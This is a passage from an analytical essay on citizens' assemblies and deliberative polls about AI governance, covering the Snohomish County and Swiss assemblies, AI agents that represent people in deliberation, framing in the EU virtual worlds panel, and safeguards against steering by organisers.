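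One can reply that panel members should not forget who they are, because a fair judgment requires knowing their interests. A member of the Irish assembly told Muradova that in its discussions of ageing, much of the personal material came from people who had dealt with elderly relatives, and that the older members had opinions because "a lot directly affects them". He thought it important for younger members to talk with the older ones. The economist James Konow, as summarized by Aguiar and colleagues, argues more generally that impartiality comes from gathering the morally relevant facts, not from ignoring who one is. In his experiments, such facts reduced the bias of people with a stake to insignificance.

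Konow's result seems to conflict with that of Aguiar and colleagues, whose outsiders became partial when they held a position of their own, but this may be because the participants learned different things. Konow's participants learned facts that bore on what was fair, while the outsiders learned only where an arbitrary procedure had put them. A panel needs to know what it is like to wait eight months for an operation, but it does not need the woman who is waiting to give her own case extra weight.

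Rawls's veil hides only which position in society is one's own, not general facts about society. *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, an article on scarce health care, proposes reasoning in this way about a society whose existing inequalities are known. In a discussion, knowledge of one's own position is hard to separate from general knowledge, because the widower knows how a disclaimer affects an evening only from his own evenings. The reply is therefore right about the discussion but less persuasive about the vote. Once he has told the others what he knows, they have the information too, and voting for what suits him adds nothing to it.

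Organizers could ask members to speak from their own experience, and then to answer the final questionnaire as if they might turn out to be anyone in the room. If a random half of the members received this questionnaire instruction and the rest received the usual one, organizers could see whether it narrowed the gap in answers between people who stood to gain and people who stood to lose. The result might also help explain gaps like those between age groups that remained after Meta's 2023 forum. If a gap closed under the instruction, it was probably due to self-interest. If it stayed open, the reason would be less clear, because people may find it hard to imagine being someone else or may sincerely disagree about what is fair.

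## Time in two citizens' assemblies on AI

Almost everything an organizer can ask of a panel takes time, including imagining that one might turn out to be anyone in the room. Two recent citizens' assemblies on AI gave their members more time than a Deliberative Poll does. One met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and the other in Snohomish County, Washington, in May and June 2026.

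### Three weekends in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, which has about 870,000 residents, asked its assembly how the county government should use AI in its own services. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, ran the event. According to the League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organisers mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and drew a representative sample from those who replied. Members received $500 each.

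KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes the three weekends. The members began by questioning experts in technology, law and government, including a former prime minister of Norway. They also reviewed a list of the AI tools the county already had, such as licence-plate readers and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. No county employees spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence, so the members could not question the people they were writing rules for. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, such as a caller trying to report a heart attack to an unhelpful automated phone system. They then drafted recommendations and posted them on the walls for others to comment on. On the third weekend they edited the drafts and voted anonymously on their phones.

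A recommendation needed 80 per cent of the vote to pass, and 35 did. The members wanted humans to make all final decisions. They also wanted regular audits of AI systems, legal recourse for residents whose data leaks, and a board of experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's use of AI. Their version of the chatbot rule requires the county to tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI communication system. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* lists this among the recommendations that won over 95 per cent of the vote, so at most one of the 29 voters opposed it.

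### Four days in French-speaking Switzerland

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. Its 40 members had a much wider remit, which was to express their concerns and expectations about AI in general and make proposals to politicians and society. They came from the 177 people who volunteered out of 734 who had answered a survey.

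EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the schedule. On the first day the members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI from an EPFL professor and met two members of the national parliament. On the second day they heard more experts and identified eight groups of issues. They met again almost two weeks later, reduced the eight groups to five and set objectives for each. On the fourth day they wrote, debated and approved their proposals. They voted when they disagreed about which proposals to keep, but the report mentions no threshold like the 80 per cent in Snohomish County.

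The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a label for work made by humans. Some are vague, such as the call to "develop and adopt protective measures" for the world of work. This is understandable, since forty people had only four days to cover every aspect of AI.

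The proposals do not include the chatbot rule, although 90 per cent of the people surveyed beforehand agreed that AI systems should always tell users they are dealing with a machine, and only 2 per cent disagreed. Perhaps the members saw no need to spend time on something nearly everyone supported. But the survey did not cover how often the reminder should appear, and on that question the interests of the widower and the woman with the false counsellor differ.

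### Minutes per proposal

New America, an American research institute, announced in *Assembling in the Age of AI* that 40 Snohomish residents had done more than 1,000 hours of collective work and produced more than 50 proposals. Barrett and Greene report that 32 people came on the first day and 29 finished. The organizers put the work at about 40 hours each, or 1,160 hours for 29 people, which fits the announced total. Dividing 1,000 hours by 40 gives 25 hours a person, which is too low because not all 40 took part. Those 25 hours would allow each person 30 minutes per proposal.

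Meta's 2023 forum covered 38 proposals in a weekend. The table assumes 12 hours of sessions for that weekend and seven hours for each of the four Swiss days. It also assumes, very generously, that people spent all their time on the proposals.

| Event | Hours per person | Proposals | Minutes per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2023 forum | 12 (assumed) | 38 | 19 |
| Snohomish County | about 40 | more than 50 | at most 48 |
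| French-speaking Switzerland | 28 (assumed) | 20 | 84 |

The Snohomish figure may be lower. KNKX reports that "several dozen" recommendations won between 50 and 80 per cent of the vote. If that means at least 36, the members voted on 71 or more recommendations and had at most 34 minutes for each.

Members also have to learn, get to know each other and work out what to propose. If the last weekend in Snohomish County took a third of the 40 hours, the assembly had 16 minutes for each of 50 proposals. If it spent two minutes reading out the chatbot rule, five on its wording and two on the vote, seven would remain for objections. At two minutes for each objection and its reply, three of the 29 members could object.

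The Swiss members wrote fewer proposals, but wrote them all on the last day. They worked in five groups, each with about four proposals. If they spent half of a seven-hour day in the groups and half in plenary, a group had about 52 minutes to write each proposal, and the other 32 members had about ten minutes to consider it.

The two timetables also differed in how much time they gave members to reconsider. The Snohomish members drafted recommendations on the second weekend and returned to them about three weeks later, so they could still raise objections they had thought of in the meantime. The Swiss members had a break of almost two weeks before choosing their five issues, but no overnight break between writing the proposals and approving them. In this respect Snohomish County had the better schedule, even though it had less time per proposal.

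Returning to earlier questions takes longest, because proposals affect each other. One group in Snohomish County wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred a limit of 5 per cent. A member might accept the higher limit only if humans check every decision, so she has to consider the two questions together. Fifty proposals make 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2). At a minute a pair, checking them all would take over 20 hours, half of the assembly's time. Twenty proposals make 190 pairs, which would take just over three hours. The proposals in most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to identify the pairs that are related.

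A narrow remit saves time, but some members may object to what it leaves out. Jessica Rhodes, a member of the Snohomish assembly, wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. According to Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, she complained that the facilitators kept telling people to "get back on point". Rhodes and a few others used their own time, without the other members, to write environmental recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to put in an appendix.

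### Why ideal reasoners never run out of time

Suppose the widower thinks of his best objection to the chatbot rule in the thirty-ninth hour, and it persuades six people, enough to defeat the rule. A 40-hour assembly would then reject a rule that a 38-hour assembly would have adopted, even though the assembly's length has no bearing on which rule is right.

Philosophers give ideal reasoners unlimited time so that their judgments don't depend on when they stop thinking. If one more hour of thought would overturn a judgment, that judgment depends mostly on when the thinking stopped. A stable judgment, one that would survive any further reflection, avoids this problem however quickly someone reaches it. On an easy question, a person might reach one in five minutes.

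The judgment has to stay stable while the person keeps taking objections seriously, since a stubborn person's opinions are stable too. On a close question, she might go back and forth forever, and even unlimited time would produce no verdict. A real group whose arguments mostly favor one side can also move further from the truth when given more time, as the six opponents of the chatbot rule did.

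A panel cannot prove that its judgment would survive all further reflection, but a later meeting or survey could show that it does not. Gaus's moderate standard would require less, perhaps only that the judgment survive a respectable amount of further reasoning. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, which sat for most of 2004, had far more opportunity to test whether its judgment would survive further reasoning than a panel that meets for a weekend.

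The margin of a vote gives some indication of how easily second thoughts could reverse the result. One recommendation in Snohomish County was that AI should be a tool for employees and not replace whole departments or types of job. It won 79 per cent of the vote, just short of approval. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one other member changing their mind would have been enough to approve it.

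If each member had a one in twenty chance of switching sides after a night's sleep, independently of the others, a recommendation that had passed with exactly 24 votes would have about a 62 per cent chance of falling below the threshold in a second vote, compared with about 0.3 per cent for one that had passed unanimously. These figures are only illustrative, because real members would influence one another. The recommendation with 24 votes would still almost certainly keep a majority. A high threshold therefore partly makes up for a lack of time, because a few changes of mind are unlikely to turn an approved recommendation into one that most members oppose.

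The only unanimous recommendation in Snohomish County was that the county should use AI only if, after weighing factors such as accuracy and accountability, it is the best solution. People will probably still agree with this after a great deal of reflection, partly because it leaves the difficult judgment to whoever decides what the best solution is.

### Whether panel opinions last

Organizers seldom test whether participants' opinions last. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how language models influence people's views, the second survey in a Deliberative Poll measures how far participants' opinions have changed. Participants normally take it while the arguments are still fresh, so it cannot show what they will think months later.

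The Swiss assembly has the same limitation. On the last day, 39 members filled in a questionnaire, and on average their reported view of AI was significantly more favourable, in the statistical sense, than before. They also rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11. People who have just finished four days of work together may feel warmly about both the work and its subject. A questionnaire six months later would help to show how far their answers reflected that mood rather than their judgment.

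A few researchers have followed up with participants after the event. In the Turku experiment on immigration, opponents of immigration who had talked only to other opponents continued to become more favourable to it over the next three weeks. James Fishkin and colleagues followed up a larger event, America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered voters in 2019. About a year later, the participants' voting intentions and actual voting differed significantly from those of a control group, which Fishkin and colleagues explain by an increase in political engagement. The result shows that a weekend event can affect how people vote a year later, but not that they still hold the opinions on particular policies that they held when it ended.

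A follow-up survey needs a control group, because opinions also change without deliberation. In Meta's 2023 forum, many people in the control group changed their answers between the two surveys, in directions that offset each other. A follow-up survey also needs to include people who had no opinion at the start, since their opinions are the newest and may be the easiest to lose. Goyal and colleagues left out "no opinion" answers when they measured change, and acknowledge that people who form a view while deliberating may differ from those who already had a stable one.

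Even a good follow-up survey would be hard to interpret. If a Snohomish member opposes the chatbot rule a year later, she may have thought of a better argument, or she may have forgotten the arguments she heard and returned to her earlier view. Only a better argument counts against the panel's judgment. Researchers would have to ask members for reasons as well as ratings to tell these cases apart.

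### When AI changes faster than a panel

More time would make a panel's judgments more stable, but the subject may change in the meantime. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) says that the Snohomish council voted for the assembly in July 2025. The members cast their final votes about eleven months later but spent only three weekends deliberating, so most of the delay came from preparation, which a shorter event would not have avoided. The Swiss members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

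Precise rules go out of date sooner than general principles. An error limit of 5 per cent, for example, may be strict for one generation of software and lax for the next. But general principles leave more for somebody else to decide. The Snohomish members tried to deal with this by recommending the oversight board, a smaller, permanent body that would apply the assembly's aims by classifying each new system by risk and working out how to audit it. This seems sensible, although the board's members would not have attended the assembly's three weekends and might not understand its aims in the same way.

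*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum post by Xiyue (2026), divides AI governance into four tasks. Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. They should not direct an emergency response either, but they can set limits on it in advance.

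Suppose the county's chatbot starts giving residents wrong evacuation routes during a flood. The county should not respond by writing to 15,000 addresses to recruit an assembly. But an assembly could have decided the year before that staff must switch off any system that gives dangerous advice, have a person answer the calls instead, and warn everyone who received the advice. Officials would still have to work out what had gone wrong, but they would already know that they could not leave the system running in the meantime, even if it was otherwise useful. However, people setting limits in advance have to foresee roughly what kind of emergency will arise. An assembly that had thought only about chatbots might have set no limits for software agents that act on their own.

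On 24 June 2026, less than three weeks after the assembly's last weekend, Snohomish County Council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* halted applications for new or larger data centres in the unincorporated parts of the county. It took effect the same day, with no public hearing beforehand. The council reasoned that if it followed its normal procedures for public participation, companies could apply for permits under the old rules while it was still writing new ones. A decision made after hearing the public might then have had little effect.

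Rhodes had wanted to discuss this subject. An assembly could not have passed the ordinance in time, but the ordinance is meant to give the county time for further study and public involvement. It requires a public hearing within 60 days and lasts six months unless the council renews it. If officials can pause an activity quickly, citizens may therefore have time to deliberate while they still have a choice. A pause is harder to arrange when people already use the technology.

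### Agents that deliberate for people

If people don't have enough time to deliberate, software could deliberate for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that each represent one person. The agent interviews the person about a question and then argues for her in a discussion with other people's agents. Another agent, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it during the discussion. In principle, a person could take part in hundreds of discussions this way, including some on technical subjects she has no time to study.

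Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions among invented people about how to govern swarms of AI agents. The participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. They had no other commitments and could have kept raising objections for as long as the researchers let them, so removing the limit on time evidently does not ensure that participants use the extra time.

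The researchers therefore gave the agents something to disagree about. Each group had to divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The researchers measured how close the group's budget came to what each invented person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

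Here pᵢ is the percentage the person would give to priority i, and gᵢ is the percentage the group gives it. If someone wants 50, 30, 10 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 of these discussions, people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. Agents may spare people the effects of accent and dress, but people can lose influence in new ways, such as by using a weaker model or asking their agent to be cooperative.

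A group of 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget. In the first, they personally joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction, out of 10, was 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when the single system wrote the policy.

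Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and speaking for oneself, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent matches the results of a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process (0.26 ÷ 0.38 standard deviations). The agents closed about 58 per cent of the gap in the direct comparison at the end of the study, and about 40 per cent in ratings during the discussions. Participants clearly preferred an agent to the single system, but how close it came to speaking for themselves depends on the measure. The study had no discussion among several humans, so it did not compare agents with anything like a citizens' assembly.

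Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but this does not establish whether an agent's further reasoning is still the person's judgment. The interview records what a person thinks before hearing the objections, while the point of giving ideal reasoners unlimited time is to find out what they would think after hearing them. If the widower's agent keeps to what he said in the interview, its arguing adds nothing to the time he has spent reflecting. If it changes its position, there must be some reason to believe that he would have changed his in the same way. Similarly, a lawyer may spend a hundred hours on a case and become convinced that her client should settle, but that does not mean the client has decided to settle.

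There is little evidence so far that software can predict such changes. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares AI agents with a Deliberative Poll held in South Korea in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each language model tested, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of survey respondents, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in 83 groups of six. They reproduced neither the panel's opinions at the start nor the way those opinions later changed. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did. An agent that has interviewed someone has more information about her than a survey record contains, and might do better. But Anthis and colleagues did not test whether their agents could predict where a person's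 own deliberation would lead.

The paper acknowledges the risk that the person is not there to reconsider. Its participants were at least following the discussions, since they rated them along the way and one complained that his or her agent had been "steamrolled". Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent had spoken for them, compared with 15.4 after they had spoken for themselves. Some of this change might have occurred if they had just answered twice. Still, it suggests how a person could make an agent's reasoning her own, by reading it, understanding it and being persuaded. The agent would then be a useful kind of personal briefing, but reading and being persuaded take human time again. The widower has not changed his mind if his agent gives way on reminders after two hundred exchanges and he reads why but still disagrees.

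## Neutral framing in the EU panel on virtual worlds

A real panel has only a few days, so somebody has to write the question, pick the experts and decide which options get an hour of discussion, usually before the members have met. An ideal reasoner doesn't need an organizer to do this. Firth's observer already knows every fact and can consider every option, so nobody has to choose which to present. In Habermas's ideal discussion, anyone who dislikes the question can raise another, and there is always time to answer both.

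Suppose an organizer asks a panel how often a companion program should remind its users that it is a machine. The widower and the woman with the false counsellor may discuss this carefully without considering whether companies should sell companionship to lonely people at all. Every member could be informed, impartial and unhurried, and the verdict would still depend on the organizer's choice of question. This differs from framing effects on individuals, which come from describing the same option in different words, because here the panel never considers some of the options.

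No organizer can frame a panel with complete neutrality, since any question leaves others out. A moderate standard of neutrality might require that people on different sides of the issue would accept the question, experts and options as a fair place to start. For example, a firm that sells companion programs and a charity that wants to ban them might both accept a question that let the panel side with either of them.

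### How the European Commission ran its panel

In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, held a citizens' panel on virtual worlds, the immersive online spaces also known as metaverses. According to the Commission's *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), 140 people from all 27 member states attended at least one of its three weekends. The organizers reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, who make up about 11 per cent of the EU's population. Members had to propose a vision, principles and actions for "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds".

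A Steering Committee of Commission officials and contractors designed and ran the panel. Some of the officials came from DG Connect, the department for digital policy, which was preparing the Commission's strategy on virtual worlds. DG Connect helped write the panel's remit and find its speakers, and the panel's recommendations fed into the strategy. The Steering Committee also chose five outside experts for a Knowledge Committee, which an official from DG Connect joined. The Knowledge Committee wrote the panel members' information kit and was responsible for keeping the evidence balanced.

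The Commission lists 24 people who spoke to the panel. Eleven worked for the Commission, although some of them did little more than welcome the members. Four were researchers, four came from non-profit organizations, three came from companies (Renault, Accenture and Ecorys), two were independent practitioners, and none came from a trade union.

The organizers also sorted the members' ideas between weekends. On the first weekend, the members made collages of a good and a bad future, and the Knowledge Committee drew four themes from the results. On the second weekend, each group picked its three most important values from the EU's existing declaration of digital rights and suggested areas for action. By the last weekend there were twelve topics, one for each group of ten or eleven people. The groups spent Saturday writing recommendations. On Sunday the whole panel heard all 23 recommendations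 in two and a half hours, about six and a half minutes each, and rated them from 1 to 6 on anonymous ballots. The averages ranged from 4.1, for using AI to help police virtual worlds, to 5.5, for training teachers. The Commission doesn't mention a minimum score for a recommendation to pass.

### What two observers saw

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, give a much less flattering account. Both attended every weekend of the panel and of a 2024 panel of 60 Belgians on AI. They took field notes, interviewed organizers, talked with members and facilitators, sorted the experts by type of employer, and coded the recommendations by theme. They use "citizenwashing" to mean creating the illusion that citizens helped make a decision when nobody seriously considered their views.

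Their main complaint about the virtual worlds panel is that its question presupposed that virtual worlds would be developed. Within their remit, members could say how the EU should support the technology but not that it shouldn't. Missions Publiques, one of the consultancies that ran the panel, had also lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology.

Petit and Oleart also describe how the members learned about the subject. The information kit listed trying on clothes virtually when shopping online as the first benefit, ahead of uses in medicine and education. When a Renault director spoke, the organizers showed a three-minute promotional film about the company's "industrial metaverse" and offered no critical view. At the end of the first weekend, the Knowledge Committee answered the members' questions together with a troupe of comedians. The Commission confirms this and says the comedians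 added "a more direct and emotional contact" with the topics. On the last Saturday, during the final drafting session, a member asked for a definition of the metaverse.

These first-hand observations seriously weaken the Commission's claim that the information was balanced. But one member's late question does not show that the others were equally confused, and Petit and Oleart did not test what the members knew.

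Petit and Oleart's most worrying evidence of steering comes from Belgium, where the organizers thought the members had become too critical of AI and changed the selection of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. Petit and Oleart say that no expert had attacked AI directly, and the organizers were reacting to the members' opinions. Organizers may reasonably add an expert when the earlier ones were one-sided, but if they keep changing the experts until the members are less critical, they can produce almost any verdict, even if every expert tells the truth.

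### Whether agreement with policy shows bias

Petit and Oleart conclude that the recommendations largely matched the EU's existing policy of investing in new technology and working with business, and so served the interests of the largest technology companies. They accept that agreement between citizens and policy is not a problem in itself. Such agreement is also weak evidence of steering, because citizens may find the policy sensible.

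The panel's agreement with existing policy may be only weak evidence that it was steered. Suppose a fairly framed panel would have agreed six times out of ten, and a steered panel nine times out of ten. Someone who initially put the chance of steering at 50 per cent should then raise it to only 60 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.5) after learning that the panel agreed. Agreement would be much stronger evidence of steering if a fairly framed panel would hardly ever have agreed, but nobody knows what this panel would have recommended if asked a more open question.

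By the same reasoning, if a panel cannot reject the development of virtual worlds, the Commission cannot treat its failure to do so as evidence of support. The Commission also reported that the citizens wanted virtual worlds to rest on EU digital rights and values. But according to the European Commission's *An EU initiative on Web 4.0 and virtual worlds* (2023), the organizers had asked for a vision based on the EU's declaration of digital rights. That request almost guaranteed agreement on this point, so the agreement reflects the instructions more than the citizens' own views.

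Linking the panel to industry requires showing that companies shaped EU policy and that EU policy shaped the panel. For the first claim, Petit and Oleart mostly cite studies of lobbying over other laws, such as the AI Act. On virtual worlds, they mention an industrial coalition whose workshops brought officials together mainly with companies and academics. None of the five companies they call big tech (Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon) appears among the panel's speakers or exhibitors. Their influence may well have been indirect, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the Commission framed the question to suit its own plans.

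Petit and Oleart also understate how much regulation the members wanted. They report that only one recommendation mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation. The text of the recommendations does not support this. In recommendation 7, the members asked for a mandatory system, backed by new regulations, for showing users how a virtual world will use their data. They asked for an EU legal act on personal data in recommendation 17, and for sanctions on companies that break rules on anonymity and digital identity in recommendation 19. Recommendation 19 averaged 5.4 out of 6, the second-highest score, while public funding for virtual worlds averaged 4.8.

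The members also resisted within their remit, coming about as close to a refusal as the question allowed. One of their eight values was that people should be free not to use virtual worlds and should suffer no disadvantage for staying out.

The charge that the outcome suited existing policy applies better to the Commission's use of the recommendations than to the recommendations themselves. Its July 2023 strategy addressed five of the 23: funding, forums for cooperation with companies and researchers, teacher training, research on health, and making the EU a pioneer. Of these, only the health research recommendation would clearly have placed a new duty on companies, to cooperate with the research. The Commission said it chose the five in view of the EU's powers and available resources. A later Commission account, *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action*, says the panel "directly inspired"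 the strategy and matches more of the recommendations to projects.

| What the members recommended | What the Commission matched it to |
|---|---|
| A mandatory system for consent to data use (7) | A project writing guidance and a voluntary-sounding "Code of Conduct" |
| An international police institution for virtual worlds (8) | A Europol observatory that tracks risks and opportunities |
| Regular forums of experts, companies, officials and users (5) | An international conference on governance |
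| EU-funded training with certificates valid in every member state (2) | Three funded projects on digital skills |

Each project is considerably milder or narrower than the recommendation beside it. A government does not have to do everything a panel asks, and an international police force for virtual worlds may be a bad idea. But an organizer who cannot control what a panel says can still choose which parts to act on and how to describe them.

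The members also gave no justification for seven of the 23 recommendations. Two of these, on funding and on making the EU a pioneer, were among the five that the strategy addressed. Cohen's ideal procedure requires reasons, but a citizen who opposes spending public money on virtual worlds learns from the panel only that others favoured it. The lack of reasons is a more serious defect for public justification than agreement with the Commission.

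### Six companies ask about AI agents

Companies rather than a government backed the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, a Deliberative Poll on AI agents that carry out tasks for users. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash worked on it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 503 participants lived in the United States and India.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Meta does not say who decided the final wording. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, describes the subject as decisions about policy and product development that involve difficult trade-offs. The companies therefore had a direct commercial interest in the answers, whoever drafted the questions.

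Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit organizations, rather than the companies themselves, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. The reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project. This compares well with the EU panel, where an official from the responsible department sat on the Knowledge Committee. But the Collective Intelligence Project had also advised the forum, and some of the reviewers answered participants' questions as experts. If the reviewers had all missed a problem in the briefing, the expert session was less likely to expose it.

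Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about it rather than guessing from language or location. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, which is a version of the chatbot rule.

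These answers help someone designing an agent. But the guiding questions did not cover whether companies should be releasing agents at their present pace, and neither Meta nor the lab reports any findings on who should pay when an agent loses a user's money, or what happens to people whose work agents take over. A participant who distrusted all six companies could ask for an approval button, but she had little opportunity to say that somebody else should decide when an agent needs approval.

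Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Most people probably do want security and privacy, so this agreement, like that in the EU panel, does not show that anyone steered the participants. But it does mean that Cohere has not yet had to do anything it would rather not do. If a forum's results embarrassed a sponsor and the sponsor followed them anyway, that would be much better evidence that companies use these events for more than market research.

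### A panel that examined a law

A month earlier, the same lab had held a Deliberative Poll on a question that no company had written. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's AI Act. The act covered software that makes or guides decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a flat, but not generative AI. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use such systems.

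A statute is a good starting point for a panel because its text is public and the organizer cannot quietly remove the awkward parts. Legal responsibility, a subject missing from the Industry-Wide Forum's reported findings, was on the agenda because Colorado's legislators had put it there. Participants also judged duties that would bind someone, which makes a vague answer less tempting.

The lab had control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. If half of each group supported a proposal, a simple comparison of participants with controls would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. The Colorado sample came from the people living under the law, but it could detect only large differences.

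A statute still contains only the options that legislators chose. They may have dropped a stricter rule after companies objected, or never thought of a better one, and a panel that goes through the law clause by clause may not notice the omission. The woman with the false counsellor could have learned a lot about hiring software at this event without getting a chance to discuss chatbots.

The options can also change after the panel has judged them. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, and that the new version is due to take effect in January 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), companies that use such systems no longer have to write a detailed risk management policy or complete a lengthy impact assessment. The new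 law also drops the separate duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" and relies on existing discrimination law instead. The participants' opinions on the old duties remain informed, but their ratings do not show whether they would have accepted this compromise, because nobody had proposed it to them.

### Safeguards, and what shows that they work

DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, thinks company control is a deeper problem with company-run events than the quality of their briefings. *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech in which DemocracyNext's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, said AI companies keep control of the agenda, leave key questions off the table and treat the public's answers as advice. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organizations it is meant to govern can ever amount to democratic oversight,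 or only helps them look legitimate. She still regards the companies' experiments as building blocks for something better.

Her question applies to governments as well. The Commission convened a panel on its own strategy and then decided what to do with the results. Academic researchers with nothing to sell face the same problem. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) examine a citizens' jury from their own project, in which about twenty Brussels residents considered how an AI system should share out electricity during a shortage. The researchers had a say in the question, the scenario, the experts and the survey. They acknowledge that the format narrowed the problem and that its results risked reaffirming the technology under discussion. Asking a jury which households the system should supply first takes for granted that software should make that decision.

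Defenders of panels propose several safeguards, including an advisory committee that vets the materials. The committee can correct false statements and add missing arguments, and members with opposing interests are likely to notice different omissions. The EU panel had such a committee, but the organizers still showed the Renault film. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned groups to vetted and unvetted briefings, so there is no good measure of how much vetting changes a verdict. A committee appointed by the organizer is also in a weak position to object to the organizer's question.

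The evidence for competing experts is somewhat better. Druckman and Nelson's experiment on framing suggests that people need to hear a rival description of the issue. At larger events, participants who hear from both sides can also reach conclusions their own party would not have expected. At one American Deliberative Poll, Colorado Politics (2026) reports, experts from both parties vetted the materials and participants questioned experts who disagreed with each other. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent. But the participants also read a briefing and talked in moderated groups, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed. Experts can also compete only over the options they are given, so two economists may argue about how to fund virtual worlds without either saying that the EU should spend the money on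 hospitals.

Publishing the materials helps outsiders find bias, even if it doesn't help the members at the time. Petit and Oleart could point to the shopping example because the Commission had published the information kit, and anyone can check their count of binding recommendations against the published text. The Belgian organizers chose not to provide an initial briefing, which left critics with much less to examine. Publication works best when it includes earlier drafts of the question and the names of speakers who declined or whom the organizers rejected, since the most important omissions don't show in the final version.

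The safeguard closest to Habermas's ideal is to let participants add their own questions. Members of the EU panel sent in more than 150 written questions, and the organizers answered 30 of them in writing between the first two weekends. Such questions, like those that small groups write in a Deliberative Poll, give participants some control over what they learn but do not let them change what they are there to decide. In Snohomish County, the environmental recommendations that Jessica Rhodes and a few others wrote appeared only in an appendix. An organizer could reserve the last morning for proposals outside the remit and have the whole panel vote on them. The members would know little about these proposals, so the votes would be better evidence of what the organizer had left out than of what an informed public would want.

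Organizers could also test their own framing the way Spada and Vreeland tested moderators. The Commission could have given six of its twelve working groups its own question and the other six a question written by critics of virtual worlds, with the same experts and the same amount of time. If both sets of groups had made much the same recommendations, the charge that the Commission's question steered the panel would have been much weaker. With only twelve groups, the test could miss a moderate difference. It would add little to the cost of the panel, though asking critics to write the question would be awkward.

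## British Columbia's assembly as a stand-in for an informed public

Most people affected by a panel's verdict take no part in reaching it, however fairly the organizer frames the question. They have to decide for themselves what the verdict means. Voters in British Columbia, Canada, did this in 2005, in a referendum on a proposal that a citizens' assembly had written.

### One assembly and two referendums

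British Columbia elects its legislature as Britain does: the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its only seat. A party's share of the seats can therefore differ widely from its share of the vote. In 1996 the party with the most votes lost the election, and in 2001 the winning party took 77 of the 79 seats with less than 60 per cent of the vote. In 2004 the provincial government created the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform to assess this system and, if its members thought they could improve on it, to propose another that would be put to a referendum.

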